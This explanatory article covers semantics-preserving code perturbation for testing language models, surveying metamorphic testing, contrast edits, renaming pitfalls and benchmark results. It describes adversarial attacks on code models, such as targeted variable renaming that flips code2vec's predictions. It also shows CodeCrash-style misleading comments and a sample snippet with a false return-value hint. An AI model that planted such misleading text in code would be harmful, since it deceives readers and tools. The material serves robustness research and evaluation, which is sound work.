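# Semantics-preserving code perturbation for testing language models

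## What it means to change code without changing what it does

Semantics-preserving code perturbation is a method for testing how language models handle programs. A tester rewrites a small part of a program without changing its behaviour, then gives a model the same task on both versions. A model that works from what the code does should succeed about equally often on the two. If it does worse on the rewritten version, it was probably relying on something else, such as a helpful variable name or a memory of the original text. Researchers have used the method on small networks that predict a function's name, on large language models that write code, and on agents that repair bugs in whole software projects.

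The simplest case fits in a few lines of Python. This function adds up the numbers in a list that are greater than 2:

```python
def f(items):
    total = 0
    for x in items:
        if x > 2:
            total += x
    return total
```

Suppose a tester asks a model what `f([1, 3, 5])` returns. The right answer is 8. The tester then renames one variable and asks again:

```python
def f(items):
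    count = 0
    for x in items:
        if x > 2:
            count += x
    return count
```

The answer is still 8, because renaming a local variable doesn't change what this function computes. But the name `count` suggests the number of matching items, which is 2. A model that answers 8 before the renaming and 2 after it probably relied on the name instead of doing the arithmetic.

The first function here is the *seed program*, the original from which the tester makes test cases. A *transformation* is a general rule for rewriting code, such as "rename a local variable". An *edit* is one application of a transformation at one place in the code, and a *variant* is the program that results from one or more edits. The model's task is *output prediction*, which means stating what a function returns on a given input without running it.

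### Two definitions of sameness

The *observable behaviour* of a program is what it returns, raises, outputs or changes outside itself, and whether it halts. A transformation is *semantics-preserving* if it leaves all of this the same. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, spell the definition out for a program P and its transformed version T(P). On every possible input:

- both return the same value or raise the same exception;
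- both have the same effects on the outside world, such as printed text or written files;
- if either one halts, so does the other.

Speed and memory use do not appear in the list, so a variant may be slower than its seed and still count as equivalent.

The phrase "every possible input" makes this requirement strict. The function `f` accepts empty lists, negative numbers, and lists containing a piece of text, on which the comparison raises an error. Renaming `total` to `count` doesn't change what `f` does on any of these. Replacing `x > 2` with `not x <= 2` can change the result. The two conditions agree for ordinary numbers but not for NaN ("not a number"), a special floating-point value that results from undefined calculations such as infinity minus infinity. Every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so given a list that holds only NaN, the seed program skips the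 value and returns 0, while the variant adds it and returns NaN. A programmer could easily approve this edit at a glance, and it would pass a test suite made of integer lists.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent in the strict sense. Studies therefore commonly use a weaker working definition, under which a variant is equivalent if it gives the same result as the seed on every test in some test suite. Mahmud and colleagues openly use this definition and note that test coverage limits the evidence. They also argue that equivalence is transitive, so a chain of semantics-preserving edits also preserves semantics. This argument is sound under the strict definition but needs more care under the working one, because they tested each transformation alone on unmodified code, and a transformation that passes there could still change the behavior of code that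 another has already rewritten.

Most problems with this kind of testing come from the difference between the two definitions. In the NaN example, a tester might record the seed's output, 0, as the right answer for both programs. A model that correctly predicts NaN for the variant is then marked wrong, so the tester's mistake appears in the results as a weakness of the model.

Such mistakes are not rare. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, implemented 39 published transformations, checked samples of the output by hand, and found that 23 of the transformations changed what the code meant. Other transformations preserve behaviour only under a loose definition. Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, included one that wraps a block of Java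 in a handler for every ordinary exception. They acknowledged that it alters how the program deals with errors. The seed would pass an exception up to its caller, while the variant catches it. By the strict definition that is a change of behaviour, though only a test that triggers the error could reveal it. A literature review by Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, classifies added print statements as dead code, meaning code that never runs. But a print statement that does run produces output, and so fails the second condition above.

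### Editing the tree instead of the text

Renaming a variable by searching for its name and replacing every match can easily change what the program does. Replacing `x` with `n` throughout a file turns `max` into `man` and `next` into `nent`, and it also rewrites any message to the user that contains the letter.

Testers usually work on the *abstract syntax tree* instead. This is the structure that a parser, the part of a compiler or interpreter that reads source code, builds from the text. Each node stands for one construct in the program, and its children are the parts of that construct. In outline, the tree for `f` looks like this:

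```
function f
  parameter: items
  assign 0 to total
  for each x in items
    if
      condition: x > 2
      body: add x to total
  return total
```

In the tree, a variable name and a piece of quoted text are different kinds of node, so a renaming rule can change variable names without changing quoted text. The tree also makes structural edits simpler. To swap the two branches of an `if` statement, a tool exchanges two child nodes and puts a "not" above the condition. A printer then turns the tree back into text with correct indentation, which is part of the grammar in Python. Mahmud and colleagues specify each transformation as a structural pattern and a rewrite rule, and call the places where the pattern matches *candidate sites*. A rule for rewriting comparisons has one candidate site in `f`, the condition `x > 2`.

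Editing the syntax tree does little to guarantee that a program keeps its meaning. If a tool renamed `total` to `x`, it would merge two variables into one. The program would still be well-formed, but `f([1, 3, 5])` would return 10. The tool must also work out which occurrences of a name refer to the same variable, since two functions in a file may each have their own `total`. Python's standard syntax tree also omits comments and spacing, so a variant printed from it differs from the seed in more than the intended edit. Passing the seed through the same parser and printer removes the extra differences.

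Transformations change the syntax tree to very different degrees. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) explains that renaming a variable changes only the labels on some leaves, and swapping two independent statements reorders two subtrees. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop removes and inserts many nodes. These differences mattered a great deal for the models of the time, because several of them took the tree, or paths through it, as input. Present-day language models take the program as text instead.

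### Testing without an answer key

A tester can find the right answer to an output prediction task by running the function. Many other tasks cannot be checked this way. If a model summarises a function in a sentence or suggests a name for it, several answers may be acceptable, and nobody has a complete list of them. Software testers call this difficulty the *oracle problem*, where an *oracle* is whatever decides whether an answer is right.

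The computer scientist Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced *metamorphic testing*, which avoids the problem by comparing a program's answers with one another. Asgari and colleagues illustrate it with the sine function. A tester may not know the correct value of sin(1.2), but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. If a program's results for 1.2 and π − 1.2 differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

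Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the general form. Let f be the system under test, with inputs from a set X and outputs in a set Y. A *metamorphic relation* is a relation R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n at least 2, that any correct system must satisfy across n related inputs and their outputs. The tester begins with one or more source inputs, constructs follow-up inputs from them, runs the system on all of them and checks the relation. For code perturbation n is usually 2. The source input is a question q about a seed program P, the follow-up is the same question about the variant T(P), and for a model M the relation is

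M(P, q) = M(T(P), q).

If a model gives different answers for the original and changed code, and the question has a single right answer, at least one of its answers is wrong. The tester can detect this error without knowing which answer is wrong. The method also makes test cases easy to produce, since one seed can yield many variants without anyone writing new answers by hand.

Satisfying the relation is necessary for correctness but far from sufficient. A model that answered 0 to every question would satisfy it, so testers who can measure accuracy need to report that as well. Zheng and colleagues point out that language models may give different responses to an identical prompt, sometimes even at settings meant to remove randomness, so a single mismatch may have nothing to do with the edit. The relation also holds only if T preserves meaning.

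### From small networks to coding agents

Early experiments, around 2020, used neural networks far smaller than today's language models. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked code2vec, a network that reads the body of a Java method and predicts the method's name. It predicted "sort" for one sorting routine with 98.54% confidence. After they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted "contains" with 99.97% confidence. When they instead added an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the original routine, it predicted "escape".

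Yefet and colleagues found these names by holding the network's weights fixed and calculating which replacement would push the prediction hardest towards a chosen wrong label. If that name failed, they repeated the step. A simpler version of the attack accepted any wrong label. On methods that code2vec had first named correctly, it succeeded 94% of the time by renaming a single variable. Random names, with the same number of attempts, succeeded about 66% of the time, so much of the fragility was there even without a targeted search. The researchers only renamed variables and added unused ones, because other rewrites would have needed deeper program analysis to ensure that the code's behaviour didn't change.

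Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, studied networks that infer the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript. Five architectures reached accuracies of 83% to 89%, but their robustness was only 45% to 52%. A prediction counted as robust if a long automated search found no permitted modification to the program that made the prediction wrong. Some permitted modifications, which Bielik and Vechev call label-preserving, change what the program computes but not the expression's type, such as replacing the number 2 with 7. The robustness figures include both these and semantics-preserving modifications, so they overstate the damage done by semantics-preserving modifications alone.

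Rabin and colleagues applied six ordinary edits to Java methods instead of searching for damaging ones. They made the edits at every eligible place, except for unused variables, which they added at a random place. They tested code2vec, a related network called code2seq, and GGNN, a graph network that adds information about data flow to the syntax tree. The table shows the percentage of transformed methods whose predicted name changed, averaged over three datasets.

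| Transformation | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | 44.9 | 48.5 | 33.4 |
| Swap two independent statements | 65.4 | 43.3 | 29.0 |
| Add an unused string variable | 33.8 | 39.2 | 38.5 |
| Exchange `for` and `while` loops | 52.3 | 44.0 | 33.2 |
| Replace `switch` with `if` | 38.4 | 32.8 | 44.8 |
| Invert a true/false variable throughout | 49.2 | 49.0 | 32.5 |

Many of the changes counted in these rates were from one wrong name to another, because the networks were poor at the task to begin with. On methods that a network had first named correctly, the rates fell to between 10% and 43% for code2vec, and to between 2% and 9% for GGNN. In the earlier study by Rabin and Alipour, renaming changed the prediction of code2seq, trained on the largest dataset, in 47% of cases. One wrong name replaced another in 40% of all cases, a right name became wrong in just under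 5%, and a wrong name became right in about 2%.

In 2023 the benchmark ReCode extended the approach to code generation, where a model writes a program instead of labelling one. The wider field was slower to take up code generation. Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 studies published between 2019 and September 2024, and found that the most common tasks were predicting method names and detecting duplicated code. CodeBERT, a model from 2020, was the most tested, in 15 studies, while only five used a GPT-type model. Java was the most common language, with 33 studies to Python's 19. The studies used 121 distinct transformations between them. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the studies, dead code in 64.5% and changes to control flow in 58%. Asgari and colleagues attribute the choice of edits largely to convenience, since renaming is easy to automate and unlikely to break a program. The literature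 is hard to search because different authors call much the same procedure metamorphic testing, adversarial attack, counterfactual examples or obfuscation.

By 2026 researchers were testing coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Mahmud and colleagues rewrote parts of real repositories and asked agents to fix reported bugs in them. The average success rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, benchmark and *scaffold* (the software that lets a model act as an agent). *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports falls of 6.0 to 14.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 such repair tasks. Neither result is directly comparable with the 94% for code2vec, because Yefet and colleagues searched for the most damaging name and counted only methods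 that the network had first got right. Mahmud and colleagues chose their edits at random and measured the change in overall success.

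## Choosing the question and the answer that should follow

The relation M(P, q) = M(T(P), q) works unchanged when the answer is a fixed value, as in output prediction. If the task is to fix a bug or finish a half-written function, the right answer is code, and code that is correct in the seed program may be wrong in the variant. So before editing anything, a tester has to decide what correct answers to the two versions must have in common. The table lists the usual choices. Its last column covers *contrast edits*, small edits meant to change the program's behaviour and therefore the right answer.

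| Task | Right answer after a semantics-preserving edit | Right answer after a contrast edit |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | The same value | A different value |
| Defect labelling (does the code contain a certain kind of bug?) | The same label | The other label, if the edit adds or removes the bug |
| Repair | A patch that passes the same tests | A patch that also deals with the new fault |
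| Code completion | An ending that passes the same tests | An ending that fits the changed code or description |
| Summarising or naming a function | A description with the same meaning | A description of the new behaviour |
| Judging whether two programs are equivalent | The same verdict | "Not equivalent", if the pair was equivalent before |

In program repair, comparing answers as text can easily mislead. Suppose a tester renames the variable `total` to `count` in a buggy function. A correct patch for the seed might contain the line `total += x`. That line would crash in the variant, where `total` no longer exists, so a correct patch there needs `count += x`. A tester who compares the patches as text would count the correct answer as a flip and the wrong one as stable. Running the same tests on both repaired programs avoids this. The edit must also leave the original bug in place, and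 if a bug report mentions the old name, the tester must update it.

Defect labels need a different check, because a semantics-preserving edit can change a program's speed or tidiness, and some labels cover those properties. Adding an unused variable doesn't change a program's behaviour, but it creates a new defect if the labels cover unused variables. Similarly, an edit that slows down a loop can create a new defect if the labels cover performance bugs. If the answer includes a line number, the correct number changes when an edit moves that line.

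Whether an edit is harmless can also depend on the task. In *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) treated reordering a function's parameters as semantics-preserving when they asked models to summarise or name the function. They did not score that edit on output prediction, where a call that keeps the old argument order can return a different result.

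### When the right completion changes

Code completion is awkward because the tester edits a whole program but shows the model only its beginning. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) took correct solutions to programming problems, edited them, and cut the original and the edited solution at the same place. A model then had to finish both, and unit tests checked whether each finished program worked.

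One of their problems asks for the largest sum along a path through a triangle of numbers. The solution repeatedly compares two neighbouring numbers, and the original prompt ends with this condition:

```python
if tri[i+1][j] > tri[i+1][j+1]:
```

In the original program, the correct completion adds the left-hand number under the `if` and the right-hand number under the `else`. In the variant, Hooda and colleagues swapped the branches and replaced `>` with `<=`, so the correct completion adds the right-hand number first. The model StarCoder wrote the same two branches both times, so its second program was wrong. Comparing only the text of the two completions would have counted this as a stable answer.

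Hooda and colleagues call their variants counterfactuals, though all their edits preserve the meaning of the full program. They set three requirements for such a variant:

- *Correctness*: the edited program still solves the task in the description, which they checked with tests.
- *Validity*: the program is grammatical and resembles code that people really use.
- *Specificity*: the edit changes one aspect of the program and leaves the others alone.

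No edit can be perfectly specific, because every edit changes infinitely many true statements about a program. Hooda and colleagues settled for edits that change as few of these as possible. For example, they flipped a condition only if it contained no method call that might change the program's state. They interpreted validity generously, accepting random five-letter variable names because such names occur in deliberately obscured or compressed code. They didn't rename function parameters, since other code may pass arguments by name.

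In tests of ten models from 2023, flipping an `if` and its `else` changed the test result on 16% to 25% of the easier problems and on 26% to 33% of problems from programming contests. Swapping two independent statements changed it on 5% to 13%. These figures count a gain the same as a loss, so they don't measure degradation. They also leave out problems that a model failed in both versions, which raises the percentages.

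How often an operator appears in the training data seems to explain part of the effect. In StarCoder's training data, `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered StarCoder's success rate by 16.9 percentage points, while the reverse replacement lowered it by only 1.5 points.

### Contrast edits

A model that ignores the code never changes its answer when the code is edited. Less obviously, a model that recognises a well-known function and answers from memory will pass every test made of semantics-preserving edits, but will keep giving the old answer after someone changes what the function does.

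Models from 2023 and early 2024 often behaved this way. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected model-written programs that were nearly right and asked models to predict their outputs without showing them the problem description. On inputs where the programs failed, models other than GPT-4 frequently predicted what a correct program would output, sometimes more often than they predicted the actual output.

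Contrast edits can detect this, but for output prediction the edit has to change the result on the input that the question uses. The function `f` from the previous section adds up the numbers greater than 2. If a tester changes `x > 2` to `x > 3`, `f([1, 3, 5])` returns 5 instead of 8. Changing the condition to `x >= 2` also changes the function's meaning, because `f` then counts any 2 in the list. But the list in the question contains no 2, so a model that still answered 8 would be correct.

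Contrast edits are easier to verify than semantics-preserving ones. For programs without randomness, a single input on which the two versions behave differently proves the meaning has changed.

Suppose a tester takes 100 seed programs and makes two variants of each, one with a semantics-preserving edit and one with a contrast edit. The tester then compares the model's answer on each variant with its answer on the seed. With invented numbers, the result might be:

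| | Answer kept | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept (100 variants) | 90 | 10 |
| Meaning changed (100 variants) | 40 | 60 |

*Stability* is the share of meaning-preserving variants on which the model keeps its answer, here 90%. *Sensitivity* is the share of meaning-changing variants on which the model changes its answer, here 60%. A tester who used only semantics-preserving edits would have measured the 90% stability but missed the 40 cases in which the model gave its old answer even though the program's behavior had changed.

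The two scores are evidence that a model responds to meaning only if they add up to more than 100%. In the example, they add up to 150%. A model that always gives the same answer has a stability of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%, and a model that changes its answer a third of the time, whatever the edit, gets 67% and 33%. The sum is 100% for any model whose answers change equally often in both rows.

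Even then, a changed answer may be wrong. Perhaps only 45 of the 60 changed answers match the new correct value. The tester therefore also needs to measure accuracy on the seeds and on both kinds of variant.

### Studies that changed the meaning

Nguyen and colleagues measured both robustness to edits that preserve a program's meaning and sensitivity to edits meant to change it. They used four edits of each kind. Those meant to change the meaning included negating a condition and replacing one arithmetic operator with another. They tested four models, including GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, on solutions that each model had written itself, so that unfamiliar code would not cause any failures.

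For summaries, robustness was the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the summaries before and after a preserving edit. Sensitivity was 1 minus the average similarity after a breaking edit. Robustness was about 0.9 and sensitivity about 0.1, so by this measure the summaries changed about as much when the code's meaning changed as when it stayed the same. In one case, negating two conditions in a test for prime numbers made it return false for every number from 2 upwards, but Code Llama's summary stayed much the same. The low sensitivity may be partly due to the measure, since two sentences can be similar overall but differ in the one word that matters.

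The models did slightly better at suggesting function names. For Java functions, they suggested the same name as before after 62% of preserving edits and a different name after 54% of breaking edits, for a sum of 116%. The sum was 107% for Python. For output prediction, the sum was about 111%, which is probably too low because a breaking edit may not change the output for the tested input.

Removing a whole condition usually changed answers the most, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the larger visible change in the code. A contrast edit should therefore be about the same size as the preserving edit it is paired with. Otherwise, a model could score well by reacting to how much text changed.

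Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, changed the meaning of code with a single line. Python lets a program reassign the names of built-in functions, so after `len, print = print, len`, `print` returns an object's length and `len` prints. They took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put such a swap before each function's header and description. Then they compared the probability a model assigned to the original body, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it assigned to a version with the two names exchanged.

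Every model tested this way always preferred the wrong body. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models tended to prefer it more strongly. Chat models instead had to choose between the two versions. Anthropic's models of the time chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, in under 4%.

This test was severe because the wrong body was real code, possibly familiar from training, and comparing probabilities gave a model no chance to reason before answering. Such reasoning can matter a great deal. The later *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3-235B which kind of edit had changed a program's meaning. It was right 44% of the time with a basic prompt and 94% when the prompt told it to reason step by step.

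A contrast edit can also change the task description, with no code involved. In *Success is in the Details*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reworded 186 easy contest problems slightly, choosing changes that would alter the solution as much as possible. In one problem, "add one" became "double one". The original solution had to pick the smallest number, but in the new problem the choice of number made no difference. Experienced competition programmers checked the altered problems and wrote solutions, which the researchers ran on the original test inputs to get the new correct outputs.

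Success rates often fell by more than 15%. The most common mistake was to solve the original problem instead of the altered one. Models trained to reason at length, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had noticeably smaller drops, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the altered problems than on the originals. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the original problems may have been in the models' training data, so part of the drop may have occurred because memorization helped less on the altered problems.

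They also trained models on altered problems. One version of Qwen2.5-Coder trained this way solved 60.8% of the altered test problems and 79.5% of the originals, compared with 59.9% and 76.3% for a version trained without altered problems. The gap between original and altered problems therefore grew slightly, which suggests that the training improved general skill more than attention to detail.

### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

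Equivalence judgements suit this method well because a tester can edit a seed to make questions with either answer. A seed and its semantics-preserving variant should get a "yes", and a seed and its contrast variant should get a "no". But the answer key usually comes from a limited set of tests, even though the question covers every possible input.

The word "equivalent" also needs a definition. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) defined it differently in the *EquiBench* prompts for each type of code. They told models to ignore rounding errors in programs that run on graphics processors, and to consider only inputs that the problem allows for contest programs. Half of the 2,400 program pairs were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The best of 17 models, o3-mini, scored 78.0%. Renamed variables were the easiest category, with scores up to 91.2%, while o3-mini scored 59.0% on the graphics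 programs. Models tended to answer "not equivalent" when two programs differed greatly in structure.

The benchmark CETBench pairs each preserving edit with a breaking one of the same type. For example, one preserving edit negates a condition and swaps the two branches, and the matching breaking edit negates the condition without swapping them. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built the benchmark from Python solutions to contest problems, using seven types of edit. They made one to five edits to each pair of programs. Programs with preserving edits had to pass all the tests for the problem, and programs with breaking edits had to fail at least one.

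The clearest results come from pairs that were identical before the edits. Oza and colleagues later added newer models, including GPT-5.1. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | "Yes" after preserving edits | "No" after breaking edits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5 | 90.5 |
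| GPT-5.1 | 90.5 | 93.0 |

DeepSeek-Coder has the highest stability of the five models because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. GPT-5.1 detected the most breaking edits but also rejected almost a tenth of the equivalent pairs. Some breaking edits were easy to spot because renaming a variable in only some places leaves a name that doesn't match. GPT-4o scored 75.5% on broken pairs in a set without any renaming.

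The word "brittle" in the title describes the small models better than the large ones. CETBench also includes pairs of different programs. When "yes" and "no" cases count equally, GPT-4o's accuracy across all pairs rose from 84.9% before the edits to 85.7% after them, and GPT-5.1's fell from 84.7% to 83.9%.

GPT-5.1 did worse on pairs of different correct solutions to the same problem. It labeled them equivalent in 57.1% of cases before semantics-preserving edits and 54.8% after, so the edits had little effect. Some of its "no" answers may have been right, because the prompt required identical outputs on any input but left out the problem description. Two correct contest solutions can differ on inputs that the contest never allows, such as an empty list, and the problem's tests would not reveal the difference.

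A model can also answer "no" correctly for the wrong reason. When Oza and colleagues read models' explanations for pairs of different solutions, they often found the claim that two different algorithms must behave differently, with no mention of the edit that had broken the program. Saghatchian and colleagues addressed this by also asking the model to identify the type of edit responsible for each non-equivalent pair. They made the pairs from 418 short Python programs, with one to five edits per pair, at most one of which changed the meaning.

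The strongest models did well on both questions. Qwen3-235B gave the right verdict on 99.7% of pairs and found the responsible edit in 93.5% of non-equivalent ones, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 98.2% and 97.1%. Mistral-Small-24B was almost as accurate on verdicts, at 94.7%, but found the responsible edit only 54.4% of the time. GPT-4.1-nano's overall accuracy of 55% obscures its strong bias towards answering "no". It was right on 99.3% of non-equivalent pairs but only 11.6% of equivalent ones.

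Scores near 100% have so far come from short programs with a few mechanical edits. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) tested o4-mini on edited Python functions averaging eight lines, and the model judged 97% of the pairs correctly. On contest solutions that people had written independently in the same language, with average lengths of 35 to 110 lines, it recognised 80% to 84% of equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of non-equivalent ones.

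## Editing names, comments and layout

Python discards comments before it runs a program, and it would run the function `f` just as well if every variable had a meaningless name. People rely heavily on comments and meaningful names when they read code. Editing names, comments and spacing therefore helps show how much a model relies on text meant for human readers. Renaming can go wrong in several ways, even though these edits look like the safest kind.

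### Renaming a variable step by step

In this example, `price(5)` returns 11:

```python
def price(net):
    total = net * 2
    def add(fee):
        return total + fee
    return add(1)
```

To rename `total`, a tool goes through five steps:

1. *Find the binding*, the place where the name gets its value. Here it is the line `total = net * 2`.
2. *Find every reference in its scope*, the part of the program where the name refers to that binding. The inner function `add` has no `total` of its own, so the `total` inside it is the outer variable and must change too.
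3. *Choose a fresh name*, which can't be a reserved word such as `for` or a name already in use there.
4. *Replace the binding and all the references together.*
5. *Check for collisions* by working out again which binding each name refers to. Every reference should lead to the same variable as before.

Suppose the tool chooses `fee`. The outer function has no variable with that name, so a check of only that function's variables would accept it. But the last line of `add` becomes `return fee + fee`, where both names refer to the parameter of `add`, and `price(5)` returns 2. The inner `fee` *shadows* the outer one, hiding it from the code inside `add`. A new name can also shadow a built-in function. If a function calls `sum()` and a tool renames one of its local variables to `sum`, the call will usually fail.

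### When renaming is unsafe

Python lets a caller pass arguments by name, which makes parameters risky to rename:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height

area(width=3, height=4)
```

If a tool changes `width` to `w` in the function but not in the call, Python raises an error because `area` no longer has a parameter called `width`. The tool can update any call in the code it has access to, but a library function may also be called from other people's projects.

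Some programs also inspect their own names while they run, which programmers call *reflection*:

```python
def label(name):
    city = "Oslo"
    return "{city}: {name}".format(**locals())
```

Here `locals()` returns the function's variables in a dictionary keyed by name. If a tool renames `city` to `town`, the dictionary has no entry for `city` and the function raises an error. `getattr` causes a similar problem because it can look up a method by a name the program builds at run time. With `getattr(report, "save_" + kind)`, renaming the method `save_csv` breaks the program only when `kind` is `"csv"`, so a test suite that never saves in that format would still pass.

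Names that are visible outside the file need the same care, because another file may import a function by name or a configuration file may refer to a class. Testers who work on whole repositories therefore tend to rename only local variables.

Mahmud and colleagues are especially cautious about renaming. They rename only variables that get their value from a plain assignment inside a function, and they reject any new name that already appears anywhere in the file. They don't rename parameters, loop variables or function names, or any variable that is assigned more than once, stores the result of a call, or is used as an argument. If they can't confirm from the code that a renaming is safe, they skip it.

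These rules leave nothing to rename in `f`, because `items` is a parameter, `x` is a loop variable, and `total` is assigned twice. The restrictions protect the program's meaning but make the test milder. Function names often summarise what a whole function does and parameters describe its inputs, as *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) points out, while local variables describe only intermediate values.

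### Choosing the new name

The choice of name determines what the test measures. The table shows the main options for the variable `total`.

| How the tester chooses the name | Example | What a lower score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered placeholder | `var1` | The model relied on information in the old name |
| Random letters | `qzkfe` | The same, or the unusual text itself caused trouble |
| Look-alike characters | `lIl1I` | The model mixed up the variables |
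| Synonym | `amount` | The model relied on the exact wording, perhaps from memory |
| Common but unrelated word | `response` | The model relied on the old name, or the new one distracted it |
| Suggestion from another model | `result` | The model is sensitive to ordinary variation in naming |
| Deliberately misleading word | `count` | The model trusted the name over the code |

Replacing a name with a synonym keeps most of its information, but synonyms can be hard to find automatically. Mahmud and colleagues take them from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and use five random letters if they find nothing suitable. WordNet covers everyday English, so its synonyms can be wrong for code, such as "twine" for "string".

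In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) had two small language models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, propose new names in buggy Java programs. The models fill a gap in the code with words that suit the context. Rabbi and Yang wanted names that a programmer might plausibly choose, so that failures could not be blamed on strange-looking code. But a name that suits the context may not keep the old name's meaning, as in one of their examples, where `temp` becomes `count`.

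*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of choosing names for output prediction. It used 37 complex programs from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and 96 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The cross-domain names came from unrelated fields such as medicine, for example `glucagon_d6`. The table shows average accuracy in percent for GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

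| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Placeholders | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Look-alike characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Cross-domain terms | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Look-alike names lowered scores the most on both benchmarks, even though they don't misdescribe the code. The models probably mixed up the variables, as a person might. The other differences on ClassEval are too small to mean much, since each program there counts for 2.7 points.

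On LiveCodeBench, misleading names did less harm than placeholders, but older models seem to have behaved differently. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that misleading or shuffled names hurt models of the CodeBERT family more than random strings did. One possible reason for the difference is that Le and colleagues prompted their models to work through each program step by step, which CodeBERT cannot do.

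Misleading names can have a stronger effect when a model writes text or code. *Poisoned Identifiers* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it rebuilt readable code from a deliberately obscured version. In *Lexical Superstition*, misleading names pushed summaries and completions towards the meaning they suggested. A wrong answer can therefore help identify its cause. If `total` is renamed `count` in `f`, an answer of 2 suggests that the name misled the model, while 7 would look more like an ordinary mistake.

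### Comments, print statements and spacing

Adding or deleting a comment rarely changes what a program does. Python's *docstrings*, the quoted descriptions at the top of a function or file, look like comments but are part of the program. Some command-line tools print them as help text, so editing a docstring can change a tool's output.

Adding a print statement that runs preserves a program's meaning only if printed output doesn't count as behaviour. Rabbi and Yang gave Java methods an extra line that prints "log". They justify this by noting that their tests check return values and ignore printed text. That is reasonable for isolated functions, but the same line could break a program whose output another program reads. The test remains fair for output prediction, because the model only has to predict what the function returns.

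Adding or removing blank lines or spaces around operators doesn't change what Python code does. A tool can also safely change every indent from four spaces to two, as long as it leaves the lines inside multi-line strings unchanged. In JavaScript, if a tool moves the value after `return` onto the next line, the function returns nothing, because the statement ends at the line break.

Unintended layout changes can also distort the results of a renaming test. Mahmud and colleagues avoid them by using LibCST, a library whose syntax trees preserve comments and spacing.

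### CodeCrash: false statements inside code

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether false statements in a program mislead models. Of their 1,279 questions, 800 come from CRUXEval, a set of short functions written by Code Llama and all named `f`. The other 479 come from LiveCodeBench and use 85 solutions that people had submitted to the programming site LeetCode. Lam and colleagues first removed all comments and standardised the layout, then made the edits and ran each variant on its input to check the result.

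They used three kinds of misleading text:

- *Misleading comments* make general false claims, such as that a variable is never used. GPT-4o wrote them, and the researchers kept those that were clearly wrong. They attached the comments to eight kinds of code construct, including loops, conditions and return statements.
- *Misleading print statements* contain the same kind of message, but as code that runs.
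- *Misleading hints* are comments that give a plausible wrong answer to the question itself.

In the style of CodeCrash, `f` might look like this with one misleading comment and one hint for the input `[1, 3, 5]`, where the right answer is 8:

```python
def f(items):
    total = 0  # This variable is never used
    for x in items:
        if x > 2:
            total += x
    return total  # The return value is 9
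```

The 17 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. The table shows the drop in their output-prediction accuracy, in percentage points. In the first three columns the models answered immediately, and in the last they reasoned step by step first. The table also includes CodeCrash's structural edits for comparison.

| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | All questions | All, with reasoning |
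|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename everything to placeholders | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 | – |
| Rewrite conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | – |
| Add useless code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 | – |
| All three edits above | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| Misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Misleading hints | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 |

The main published result is an average drop of 23.2%, or 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning. These are relative drops, so they look larger than the same drops in percentage points. For example, a fall from 60% to 48% is 12 percentage points but counts as 20%. The combined structural edit has half the weight in the average, so the average doesn't measure only the effect of misleading text.

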